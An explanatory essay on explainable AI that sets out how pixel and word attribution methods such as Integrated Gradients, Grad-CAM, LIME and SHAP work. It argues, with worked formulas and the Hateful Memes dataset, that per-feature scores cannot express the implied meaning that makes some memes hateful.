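# Why pixel and word attribution struggles to explain classifiers that rely on implied meaning in images

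## Images whose meaning depends on outside knowledge

Attribution methods explain a machine-learning model's decision by scoring how much each part of the input contributed to it. In a photograph the parts are usually pixels or regions, and in a caption they are words. The scores are easy to interpret when the evidence is visible in the picture. If a program labels a photograph "dog", for example, the highest scores lie over the dog. The scores are harder to interpret when the decision depends on something that no part of the picture shows. *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020) gives an example. The sentence "look how many people love you" and a photograph of a tumbleweed are each harmless, but the sentence becomes an insult when it is placed over the photograph.

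A meme, a captioned picture that people copy, alter and pass on, can insult you by implying that nobody loves you, even if the word "nobody" appears in neither the picture nor the caption. Memes rely heavily on this kind of implied meaning, which a viewer understands only by adding outside knowledge or combining the image's parts. Social media companies receive far more memes than their staff could inspect, so they use classifiers, programs that sort inputs under fixed labels such as "hateful" and "not hateful". When a classifier flags a meme, someone will want an explanation of the decision.

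### The Hateful Memes dataset

Kiela and colleagues at Facebook AI built a collection of 10,000 memes to test whether software can combine a picture with its caption. They filtered more than a million images from public groups in the United States down to 162,000 memes. They removed any meme containing a slur, since software could identify it as hateful from the text alone. Annotators then rebuilt the remaining memes by laying the original text over stock photographs that kept the meaning. Other annotators judged whether each result was hateful, defined as attacking people for characteristics such as race, religion, sex or disability. The tumbleweed meme is mean but not hateful by that definition. It is not in the dataset; the researchers made it up because they did not want to print real hate speech so prominently.

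The dataset's main device is the benign confounder, a copy of a hateful meme with the image or caption replaced so that it is no longer hateful. In the tumbleweed example, one confounder keeps the caption and shows a crowd of people. Another keeps the tumbleweed and changes the caption to "look how many people hate you". A classifier that reads only captions must give "look how many people love you" the same label over a tumbleweed and over a crowd, so it gets one of the two wrong. A classifier that uses only images likewise mislabels one of the two tumbleweed memes. In the test set, 40% of the memes are hateful through the combination of image and caption, and another 40% are confounders, half with a new image and half with a new caption. Another 10% have an image or caption that is hateful by itself, and the remaining 10% are unrelated harmless memes.

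A classifier can use both the picture and the caption without combining them. For example, a program could score each one separately and flag the meme when the sum passes a threshold. It would get the insult and both confounders right as long as the tumbleweed with "love you" was the only one of the three pairings to pass the threshold. But it cannot also get the fourth pairing right, a crowd with the words "look how many people hate you", which is another insult. Together, the two insults contain the same pictures and captions as the two harmless memes, so each pair has the same total score. The two insults therefore cannot both score above a threshold that both harmless memes fall below. Benign confounders never include this fourth pairing because it is an insult.

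The first results fit this account. On a test set where guessing would score 50%, Kiela and colleagues measured about 53% accuracy for classifiers that used only the image and 63% for one that used only the text. Averaging the outputs of an image model and a text model also gave 63%, so the image added almost nothing. The best system they tried, which processes image and caption together, reached 69.5%, compared with 84.7% for people.

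Scores have risen considerably since. In the competition that followed, Velioglu and Rose placed third of 3,173 entrants with 76.5% (*Detecting Hate Speech in Memes Using Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches*, 2020). *Learn Before You Judge* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 83.5% with a fairly small seven-billion-parameter model. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the competition used a new test set and later papers differ in which test images they use. Even so, software now comes close to the human score on this task.

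### Where the missing meaning comes from

Sometimes the viewer has to recognise a reference to understand an image. *They Said Memes Were Harmless — We Found the Ones That Hurt* (Tripathi, Kashyap and colleagues, 2026) describes a meme in which the cartoon character Pepe the Frog appears with the caption "Welcome to our neighborhood". The meme is a friendly greeting unless the viewer knows that the American alt-right adopted the frog as a symbol, which makes it a warning to certain people to stay away.

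Understanding a reference can require more than one piece of outside knowledge. *Decoding the Underlying Meaning of Multimodal Hateful Memes* (Hee, Chong and Lee, 2023) discusses a picture of a girl with a caption about an oven and a smell of gas. The viewer must recognise Anne Frank and know how the Nazis murdered Jews. The researchers asked four annotators to write down why each of 3,228 memes was hateful. They gave the annotators names that an image-search service had found for the people and things in each picture, and encouraged them to look up whatever was unfamiliar, which suggests that people, too, may need information from outside the image.

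In other memes, every element is familiar and the meaning comes from combining the picture and caption. The tumbleweed meme is the clearest example. *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?* (2025) gives an example aimed at a group, using a caption from the Hateful Memes dataset that contains the word "blast". The word means a good time when the photograph shows friends at a concert, but it suggests an explosion when the photograph shows a man in traditional dress, which makes the meme racist.

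The "blast" meme also depends on a third ingredient, a stereotype that the viewer knows, whether or not he believes it. *Unpacking Hateful Memes* (2025) builds a general account on this ingredient, drawing on philosophical work about hate and hate speech. It argues that a hateful meme combines a false claim with a presupposed context, an unstated assumption about who is good and who is bad. Its leading example shows a white police officer giving a Black child a friendly handshake, captioned "good guy police officer, capturing them young". The caption casts the officer as good and "them" as bad. It also misdescribes the picture, since nobody is capturing anyone, and insinuates that Black children are future criminals. The photograph doesn't show that stereotype, but the caption would lose much of its force if the child were white.

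On this view, neither a presupposed context nor a false claim is enough on its own. A presupposed context alone may express only an opinion, such as that the police are right to arrest young offenders. A caption that describes a volcanic eruption as a handout of baked potatoes makes a false claim, but it may be a joke if it lacks the presupposed context.

The account fits its own examples well but probably does not cover every case. The Hateful Memes dataset defines hate speech to include calls to exclude a group and mockery of hate crimes, neither of which has to assert anything false. The experiments in *Unpacking Hateful Memes* do little to settle the question. Adding a component for presupposed context to a classifier that already has one for social knowledge raises accuracy on Hateful Memes only from 79.3% to 79.4%, though the gain is about ten points on a set of memes about American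 politics. The more modest claim that a meme can depend on a belief it never states still holds.

A meme's meaning can also depend on the post it appears in. Xing, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI Ready for Multimodal Hate Speech Detection?*, collected 2,455 memes from X, 4chan and Weibo, along with their posts. Some of the memes look ordinary on their own but are hateful when read with the post. Most earlier datasets leave the post out. The models Xing and colleagues tested often did no better, or did worse, when given the post.

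Some direct evidence suggests that classifiers lack background knowledge. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that one model, Qwen2-7B, perfectly described the literal content of a meme about a family trip in Mexico but missed its cruel irony. Xu and colleagues tried to supply the missing knowledge by training a seven-billion-parameter model on notes about each training meme. They generated the notes from Wikipedia articles to explain the text, the picture and what the two mean together. The model reached 75.6% on Hateful Memes after ordinary training on labels, and 81.9% when it was trained on the notes first. However, the notes came with the correct label attached, so part of the gain may reflect extra training on the labels.

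### How a network stores what no image contains

Modern classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a program runs examples through the network, measures the error in the output and nudges the weights to reduce it. The network turns each input into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the input in all later steps. Inputs that the network treats as similar have embeddings that point in similar directions, and the usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings.

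*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) introduced CLIP, which has one network for images and one for text. Both produce embeddings in the same space, so a picture's embedding can be close to a sentence's. Radford and colleagues, at OpenAI, gathered 400 million images from the internet with their accompanying text. At each training step, they compared every image with every text in a batch of 32,768 pairs. Training raised the cosine similarity of the true pairs and lowered that of the more than one billion mismatched pairs in each batch. The finished model can classify pictures without further training. The user writes the possible labels as text, and CLIP selects the one whose embedding is closest to the picture's.

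VisualBERT combines its inputs much earlier. Li, Yatskar and colleagues (2019), in *VisualBERT*, started from BERT, a network that processes text. They used an object detector to cut the image into regions, turned each region into a list of numbers, and fed regions and words into the same stack of twelve layers. Each layer updates the numbers for every word and region by mixing in numbers from the others, a step called self-attention. They trained the network on about 100,000 photographs, each with five captions, to fill in missing words using the picture and to tell whether a caption belonged to it. A developer then trains the network further on data for a specific task, such as labelled memes. VisualBERT is the system that scored 69.5% in 2020. Models that process images and text together, like these two, are called vision-language models.

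The pixels of a cartoon frog contain nothing about politics, but CLIP could learn a political association for Pepe the Frog from its training data. If many web pages in that data pair the frog with text about the far right, each pair adjusts CLIP's weights so that pictures of the frog move closer to such text. After enough pairs, CLIP will also place a new picture of the frog near that text, even if the picture's own caption is a friendly greeting. The weights then hold an association learned from thousands of other images, and a classifier that uses CLIP's embeddings can draw on it.

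Experiments are needed to tell whether a particular network has stored a particular association, and much depends on its training data. VisualBERT was trained on captions of everyday photographs, so it had little chance to learn what a cartoon frog stands for, although it inherits associations between words from BERT. Whether an association comes from captions or from BERT, the picture only triggers it, so an attribution method that scores parts of the picture is scoring the trigger rather than the association itself.

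### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. An explanation can have either property without the other. They give the example of a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation for it. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge may rely on reasoning that the model never used, which may be worse than having no explanation.

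Asking people is therefore a poor test of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system, because they would trust the model less when they saw highlighted punctuation. Yet people would learn nothing from the highlights about how the model worked. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation always loses something by simplifying the model, so it should be judged on whether it is faithful enough for its purpose.

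An explanation may also be unable to express the reason for a classification when that reason is an implied meaning. A heatmap, which usually displays attribution scores over an image, can mark only the pixels, regions and words that the model receives. Suppose a heatmap of the tumbleweed meme correctly shows that the model relied on the tumbleweed and the word "love". It will make sense to someone who already understands the insult, but anyone else will learn only where to look, not what is insulting.

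How much an explanation needs to reflect the model's reasoning depends on who uses it. A moderator has to decide quickly whether a post breaks a rule, and her question is mostly about the meme. A plausible explanation can serve her well if it is right about the meme, even if the model reached its decision another way. Hee and colleagues argue that she needs more than a general category such as "race", and that the explanation should give the specific group under attack and the reason in a sentence. *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) found that structured explanations cut professional moderators' decision time by 7.4%. Generic explanations made no difference to their speed, and the moderators often ignored them.

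Developers want an explanation to show what the model used, and *FBHM* (Bhaskar, Rizwan and colleagues, 2026) shows why. Bhaskar and colleagues made 5,000 memes from 500 originals, each in ten versions that differ only in the group under attack. They then tested models on a 100-point scale that weighs hateful and harmless memes equally. A version of Alibaba's Qwen3 that they had trained on the Hateful Memes dataset scored 74 on that dataset and 46 on the new one. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini fell from 74 to 50. They did not test the largest models. They conclude that the models rely on shortcuts peculiar to the older datasets. That may well be true, but the new memes also include distorted lettering and slurs in algebraic code, so they may just be harder. Test scores alone cannot separate these two possibilities, but a faithful explanation of the models' decisions could help.

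A user whose meme is removed needs to know what the platform thinks it means, and that interpretation has to be the actual reason for the removal, or she has nothing real to contest. Bhaskar and colleagues found that models often flag posts that argue against hate, apparently because hostile words appear near a group's name. If that happened to her, a written explanation that called her meme prejudiced would be plausible but false. A heatmap highlighting the group's name might be faithful to the model, but it wouldn't tell her what the meme was taken to mean.

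## How attribution methods score pixels and words

A feature is any part of an input that an attribution method scores separately. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, write the model as a function F that turns an input x = (x₁, …, xₙ) into a single output, such as the probability that a meme is hateful. An attribution is a list of numbers (a₁, …, aₙ), where aᵢ is feature xᵢ's contribution to the output. The methods below calculate these contributions differently, but all return one number per feature.

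### Features of a picture and its caption

A colour photograph usually enters a model as three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue brightness. Methods that score pixels score each colour value, then combine the three scores into one heatmap value, for example by adding them or keeping the largest.

VisualBERT works on detected image regions, such as the box around a tumbleweed, so an attribution normally has one score per region. Many newer models divide the image into a grid of square patches instead. Most models split captions into word pieces, which can be whole words or fragments, so "tumbleweed" might become "tumble" and "weed". Each piece enters the network as an embedding of perhaps several hundred numbers, and users usually add up the scores of those numbers to get one score for the piece.

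An explanation can also use coarser features than the model does. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) argue in *Why Should I Trust You?* that no user could make sense of hundreds or thousands of contributing features. Their method scores whole words and super-pixels (connected patches of similar pixels).

### Gradients and saturation

The gradient for a feature is the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes slightly and everything else stays fixed. Training uses gradients to adjust a network's weights, and the same procedure can calculate gradients for all the input features in a single backward pass.

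Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, turned these gradients into heatmaps. Their reasoning starts from a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results. There, the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but close to a particular image I₀ a linear function approximates it:

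F(I) ≈ w·I + b, where w = ∂F/∂I at I₀

Simonyan and colleagues scored each pixel by the largest absolute gradient across its three colour channels. The brightest pixels in the resulting map are those where a small change would alter the output most.

A common variant multiplies each gradient by the feature's value, giving xᵢ × ∂F/∂xᵢ. This also comes from linear models, where each feature adds exactly its weight times its value to the output.

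Both methods can miss important features when the output has stopped rising. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with a function of one feature:

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

The output is 0 at x = 0, rises steadily to 1 at x = 1, and stays at 1 for larger x. At an input of x = 2 the function is flat, so the gradient and the input times the gradient are both 0, which would mean that x contributed nothing. But x is the only feature, and raising it from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1.

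This problem is called saturation. A real network's output is seldom perfectly flat, but a nearly flat output causes much the same problem. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the example of 1 − e^(−5x), which rises by 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1 but has a gradient of only 0.034 at x = 1. A meme classifier could behave the same way. If a caption contains far more evidence of hate than the classifier needs, a slight change to any one word will barely change the output, so every word will have a small gradient.

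### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues designed Integrated Gradients to avoid saturation. The user first chooses a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of evidence. For pictures this is often a black image, and for text it is often a set of embeddings filled with zeros. The method then moves from the baseline to the real input in a straight line, so that a black image gradually brightens into the photograph. It averages each feature's gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the total change in that feature:

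IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example above, the baseline is 0 and the input is 2, so the path passes through the points 2α. The gradient is 1 during the first half of the path, while 2α is below 1, and 0 during the second half, so its average is ½. The feature changed by 2, so its score is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the whole rise in the output.

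Software approximates the integral with a sum over a limited number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the sum within 5% of the exact value, although a translation network needed up to 1,000.

The gradient of 0 is correct, because a small change in x at x = 2 does not change the output. Integrated Gradients measures how much x contributed to the difference in output between the input and the baseline, so its score of 1 does not mean that slightly lowering x would lower the output.

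### Completeness and implementation invariance

When a heatmap looks strange, it is hard to tell whether the method has failed or the model really relies on strange evidence. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore judged methods partly by axioms, mathematical properties they thought any good method should have.

Completeness requires the scores to add up to the difference between the output for the input and the output for the baseline:

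Σᵢ Aᵢ(x, x′, F) = F(x) − F(x′)

If a classifier gives a meme a 0.9 probability of being hateful and gives the baseline 0.1, a complete attribution method assigns the pixels and word pieces scores that total 0.8. A word with a score of 0.2 then accounts for a quarter of the difference. Integrated Gradients is complete because adding up the small changes in the output along a path from the baseline to the meme gives the total change. Plain gradients are not complete, and input times gradient is complete only for linear models.

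Implementation invariance requires the scores to depend only on which outputs the model gives for which inputs, and not on how its builders arranged the arithmetic:

if F₁(z) = F₂(z) for every input z, then A(x, x′, F₁) = A(x, x′, F₂)

Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate the axiom with two small networks:

f(x₁, x₂) = max(0, max(0, x₁) − 1 − max(0, x₂))

g(x₁, x₂) = max(0, max(0, x₁ − 1) − max(0, x₂))

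The networks f and g always give the same output. For the input (3, 1), that output is 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives the features scores of 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks. DeepLIFT, which passes contributions backwards through the network one layer at a time, gives 1.5 and −0.5 for f but 2 and −1 for g. Sarpong and Commey list DeepLIFT's common "Rescale" rule as implementation-invariant in one of their tables, but these two networks are a counterexample.

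Integrated Gradients relies on gradients, which depend only on the function a network computes. Two networks that produce the same output for every input therefore get the same scores, even if they reach those outputs by different internal steps. This matters when the reason for a decision is an implied meaning.

Satisfying axioms does not make a score easy to interpret. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied methods that are both complete and linear. By linear they mean that if a model only adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get alone. They proved that, for reasonably flexible models, a positive score from such a method does not generally mean that increasing the feature would increase the output, and a score of zero does not generally mean that changing the feature would have no effect.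 This is partly because the scores must account for everything that happens between the input and a baseline that may be far away, as they did at x = 2.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM draws its map from a layer inside the network. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) designed it for convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. Each filter produces a grid of numbers called a feature map, with high values wherever the filter's pattern appears. Filters in early layers respond to edges and colours, while those in later layers respond to larger things such as a dog's face.

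The method starts with the last convolutional layer, because its filters pick up the most meaningful patterns that still have a position in the image. Call the layer's feature maps A¹, A², and so on, and let y be the model's score for the label under study. Grad-CAM first calculates how much y would change with each cell of a feature map, and averages over all Z cells to get a weight for that map:

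αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

It then multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the maps together and sets negative values to zero:

L = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

The result is a coarse grid, 14 by 14 cells in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used. Software enlarges it into a map that covers the photograph. In their leading example, a photograph of a dog and a cat, the map for each label covers only that animal. An older method based on modified gradients produced almost the same picture for both labels.

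Grad-CAM is not complete, since its values do not add up to any difference in the output. It also adds all the filters together into one map, which shows where the important filters responded but not which filters they were.

### Hiding parts of the input

Perturbation methods change the input, run the model again and record how the output changes. They need no gradients, so they work even on a model whose internals are hidden.

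Occlusion is the simplest attribution method. It hides one patch of an image at a time, and the patch's score is the model's output for the original image minus its output with the patch hidden. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across photographs and recorded the probability of the correct label at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face made the probability of "Pomeranian" fall sharply, and the model's top label became "tennis ball".

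Hiding one word or part of an image at a time can miss evidence that appears twice. If either of two insulting words is enough to make a classifier flag a caption, the classifier still flags it when only one is hidden, so both words score zero.

Ribeiro and colleagues' method, LIME, hides many features at once. It makes thousands of copies of the input, each with a random selection of words deleted or super-pixels greyed out, and runs the model on every copy. It then looks for a linear model g that gives similar outputs. Each copy z has a list z′ of ones and zeros showing which features remain, and g(z′) = w·z′ is the sum of the weights of those features. LIME chooses the weights w to make this total as small as possible:

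Σ π(z) (F(z) − g(z′))²

π(z) is larger for copies that resemble the original, so the fit is best near it. LIME also limits how many features can have nonzero weights and uses those weights as the explanation.

Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to expose a flaw in a classifier trained to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. The classifier was right on 94% of held-out examples, but LIME showed that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. In this case the highlighted words were enough to reveal the flaw, because "Posting" clearly has nothing to do with religion.

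SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, bases its scores on game theory. In 1953, the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a group's winnings among its members. If the members join one at a time, each adds some amount to the total. A member's Shapley value is the average of that amount over all possible joining orders.

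Suppose a classifier outputs 0.1 for a meme with both picture and caption hidden, 0.2 with only the picture visible, 0.3 with only the caption visible and 0.9 with both visible. Revealing the caption first raises the output from 0.1 to 0.3, a gain of 0.2. Revealing it after the picture raises the output from 0.2 to 0.9, a gain of 0.7. The caption's Shapley value is the average of these gains, 0.45. The same calculation gives the picture 0.35, and the two values add up to 0.8, the total rise from 0.1 to 0.9.

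For n features, with v(S) as the output when only the features in a set S are visible, the formula is:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S that leaves out feature i. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i, and the second is the gain from adding i to S.

Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only scores of this additive kind with three properties. The first is local accuracy, another name for completeness. The second is that a missing feature scores zero. The third is consistency, which means that a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of other features.

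The number of sets doubles with every extra feature, so exact calculation becomes impractical beyond about 20 features. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP makes an estimate by fitting a linear model much as LIME does, but with different weights. A copy with k of the n features visible has the weight

(n − 1) / [C(n, k) × k × (n − k)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of n. Copies with almost everything hidden or almost everything visible count most. With these weights and every possible copy, the fit gives exact Shapley values. In practice the software uses a sample of copies.

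### How heatmaps go wrong

Different methods can give different scores even when each is calculated correctly. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first feature because it is the smaller one at every point along the path from the baseline to the input. Shapley values split the credit equally because the output stays at 0 until both features are changed to their input values. Sarpong and Commey cite a study in which Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means they ranked the features identically.

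Integrated Gradients scores also depend on the choice of baseline. Sarpong and Commey use the function x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). To apply it to the tumbleweed meme, let x₁ be 1 if the tumbleweed is present and x₂ be 1 if the caption is present, so that the output is 1 only when the meme has both. With a baseline that has neither, the method gives each a score of ½. With a baseline that already has the tumbleweed, it gives the caption 1 and the tumbleweed 0. Both results are correct for their baselines, but a reader who doesn't know which baseline was used can't tell what the scores mean.

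With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients always gives a black pixel a score of zero, even if it belongs to black lettering that the model relies on, because the method scales each pixel's score by its difference from the baseline. Sarpong and Commey also cite work by Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee in which switching from a zero baseline to an average image could reverse the sign of most features' scores.

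Perturbation methods can mislead because a photograph with grey holes in it is unlike the images the model was trained on. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that the model's output may fall because the image is strange rather than because the hidden part mattered. Kernel SHAP has a similar problem, since it usually fills in hidden features as if they were independent of the visible ones. Hooker and colleagues, whose work Sarpong and Commey describe, proposed a test that avoids running a model on unfamiliar images. They remove the highest-scoring features from the images, train a new model on what remains, and check whether its accuracy drops more than it does after random removal. The test takes a lot of computation, and it examines a newly trained model rather than the one that needed explaining.

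Some maps hardly depend on the model. In an experiment that Sarpong and Commey summarise, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's trained weights with random numbers, which destroys everything it has learned. A faithful map should then change drastically, but maps from guided backpropagation, a method that discards negative signals as it works back through the network, looked much the same. Plain gradients and Integrated Gradients passed the test, and the evidence on Grad-CAM is mixed. Passing is only a minimum requirement, since a map can change with the weights and still misrepresent how the model uses them.

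Grad-CAM has become harder to interpret as image models have changed. Vision transformers, which have replaced convolutional networks for much image work, cut an image into patches and mix information between them at every layer. They have no convolutional feature maps, so researchers must choose something else inside the network to compute Grad-CAM from. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, counted well over 100 plausible choices for one standard model. When they tried many of them on a photograph of a terrier, some maps highlighted the dog, some highlighted its surroundings and some were nearly blank.

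Wall and colleagues then read 175 papers that had applied Grad-CAM or a similar method to vision transformers. Only 26 justified their version or cited earlier work they had followed. Another 101, or 58%, cited only methods designed for convolutional networks. The papers came from a few large conferences and one journal, so the proportions may differ elsewhere. Still, readers of most of these papers could not work out how the authors had made their heatmaps, and authors were free to pick the most convincing heatmap.

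The problem is worse for models that process images and text together, which appeared in 54 of the papers. In some of these models, a researcher can compute the map from the image patches alone or from the links between patches and words. The links give a separate map for each word in the caption, and Wall and colleagues found that the choice of word and layer could change the map considerably.

Researchers can reduce these faults in particular maps by reporting their baseline, trying several, and discarding methods that fail the random-weights test. But a map can be faithful and still leave out the reason for a decision. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The brown tint covers the whole picture, so no selection of super-pixels can explain the label, however accurately LIME scores them. Every method described here locates evidence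 in the input, and *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao et al., 2025) distinguishes explanations that do this for images from those that break a prediction down into concepts.

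## What a map of scores leaves out: the mathematical arguments

The sepia photograph is a special case because the evidence covers the whole picture. Implied meaning poses a more general problem because it may not be in the picture at all. Four mathematical arguments suggest that scores for pixels and words cannot express such a meaning, even when the scores are faithful to the model. The arguments vary in strength, and there are good replies to some.

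### Scores refer only to parts of the input

For a photograph captioned "look how many people love you", pixel and word attribution gives a score to each pixel and each of the six words. The word "nobody" is not among them, so no set of scores can express the implied meaning, "nobody loves you". A better formula would not help, because it would still score only the same pixels and words.

This follows from the definition of an attribution, so it is hard to dispute. It is less clear how much it matters, because readers bring their own knowledge to a heatmap. Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The scores clustered on a few spots that look like lesions. They were positive around the edges and negative inside, which suggests that the network relies on the lesions' boundaries. An eye specialist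 can recognize the lesions in the heatmap even though the list of scores has no entry for "lesion".

The same researchers trained another network to predict what type of answer a question needs. In a question about the basketball player Charles Oakley, a high score on "charles" showed that the network treated the name as a sign of a yes-or-no question, though a name is obviously poor evidence of that.

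When a heatmap highlights Pepe the Frog, even a moderator who knows about the character's political use can only guess why it mattered, because the heatmap does not show whether the network relied on that implied meaning.

### A pixel's score adds up its effects through every concept

Suppose that the network does represent the missing meaning internally. The classifier can then take the form f(x) = h(c(x)). Here c turns the input into a list of concept values c₁, c₂ and so on, such as how strongly the network detects a cartoon or a hate symbol, and h turns those values into the output. The chain rule of calculus gives the gradient for feature i:

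∂f/∂xᵢ = Σₖ (∂h/∂cₖ) × (∂cₖ/∂xᵢ)

Each term is the effect of xᵢ on the output through one concept. Integrated Gradients averages this gradient along its path, so its score is also a sum over concepts:

IGᵢ = Σₖ IGᵢₖ, where IGᵢₖ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ (∂h/∂cₖ)(∂cₖ/∂xᵢ) dα

Suppose a meme contains a cartoon frog, which we treat as a single feature. In one network, the frog contributes −0.2 through the concept "cartoon", because most cartoons are harmless, and +0.9 through "hate symbol", so its score is 0.7. In another network, it contributes +0.7 through "cartoon" and nothing through "hate symbol". The two heatmaps are identical, although the first network has detected a hate symbol and the second flags cartoons in general. If each concept contributes in proportion to its value, a cartoon duck that isn't a hate symbol would lower the first network's output by 0.2 but raise the second's by 0.7.

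Researchers can keep the separate terms instead of adding them up. Dhamdhere and colleagues defined these terms for neurons instead of concepts in *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) and called them "conductance". A neuron is one of the values a network calculates between its input and its output. The terms form a table with a row for each input feature and a column for each neuron. Each row adds up to the feature's ordinary Integrated Gradients score, and each column adds up to the neuron's total conductance, which measures how much the neuron mattered but not which pixels it responded to. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) builds similar tables and adds up the columns, because it focuses mainly on hidden neurons.

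The full table can be slow to compute because it needs gradients for every neuron in a layer, while standard software is fast at finding the gradients of a single output. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) proves that the column totals equal Integrated Gradients along a path through the neurons' own values, so ordinary gradient software can calculate them without the table. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) offers a shortcut for a single patch of an image. If a heatmap highlights a face, for example, the shortcut estimates how much of that highlight passes through each neuron.

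The summation argument therefore shows that an ordinary heatmap discards information, not that the information is impossible to recover. But the table's columns are labeled with neuron numbers rather than names such as "hate symbol", so someone still has to work out what each neuron represents, and one concept may be spread over many neurons.

### Networks that behave the same but use different concepts

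The two frog networks give different outputs for other cartoons, so a developer could tell them apart by testing more images. But Integrated Gradients also gives identical heatmaps to networks that no such test could separate, because it satisfies implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues treat every step between input and output as an implementation detail. If a network represents a meme's meaning at one of those steps, the axiom excludes that representation from the explanation by design.

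One network could flag memes by detecting hate symbols, and another by comparing each meme with an enormous list of stored pictures. If the two always gave the same output, their heatmaps would have to be identical, even though only the first had anything like the concept of a hate symbol.

A good reply to this argument is that if two networks always give the same output, they flag the same memes and make the same mistakes. The concepts inside them therefore make no difference to someone who only wants to know which memes they will flag. Sundararajan and colleagues also point out that training can arrive at different weights for the same function by chance, and they think scores should not depend on such accidents.

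The reply is less convincing when a developer plans to change the network. If the frog lost its political meaning, she might be able to weaken one association in the symbol-detecting network, but she would have to find and delete many stored pictures in the other. Further training could also affect the two networks differently. In practice, large networks with exactly the same outputs are probably rare. The more common worry is that two networks share a heatmap for one meme but behave differently on others, as in the frog example.

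Giving up the axiom would not solve the problem either. DeepLIFT, which violates the axiom, can give different scores to equivalent networks, but it still returns one number per feature and does not identify concepts.

### Evidence that counts only in combination

Let x₁ be 1 when the picture is visible and x₂ be 1 when the caption is visible, and compare the function used earlier for the tumbleweed meme, f, with a simple average, g:

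f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂

g(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ + x₂)/2

Both classifiers output 1 for the whole meme and 0 when everything is hidden. With only the picture visible, f outputs 0 and g outputs ½, because f requires both the picture and the caption, while g adds up separate evidence from each. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) still gives the picture and the caption ½ each in both classifiers. For f, the gradient with respect to x₁ equals x₂, which rises steadily from 0 to 1 along the path and so averages ½. For g, the gradient is ½ throughout.

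Most other complete methods give the same answer. Swapping x₁ and x₂ changes neither function, so any method that treats interchangeable features alike must score them equally. Completeness requires the two scores to add up to 1, so each must be ½. Shapley values, for example, meet both conditions. Occlusion, which is not complete, does separate the classifiers, because hiding either input lowers the output of f by 1 and the output of g by only ½.

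The ambiguity can affect which posts a platform removes. In the earlier example, the picture had a Shapley value of 0.35 and the caption 0.45. A purely additive classifier would have the same Shapley values if it output 0.1 with everything hidden, 0.45 with only the picture visible, 0.55 with only the caption visible and 0.9 with both. A platform that removes anything scoring above 0.5 would remove the caption even with no picture if it used the additive classifier, but not if it used the earlier one, which gave the caption alone 0.3.

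A pairwise interaction score measures what two features add together beyond what each adds alone:

f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0)

The interaction score is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for f and 1 − ½ − ½ + 0 = 0 for g. In the Shapley example, it is 0.9 − 0.2 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.5, compared with 0 for the additive classifier. The interaction score therefore provides the information missing from the separate scores.

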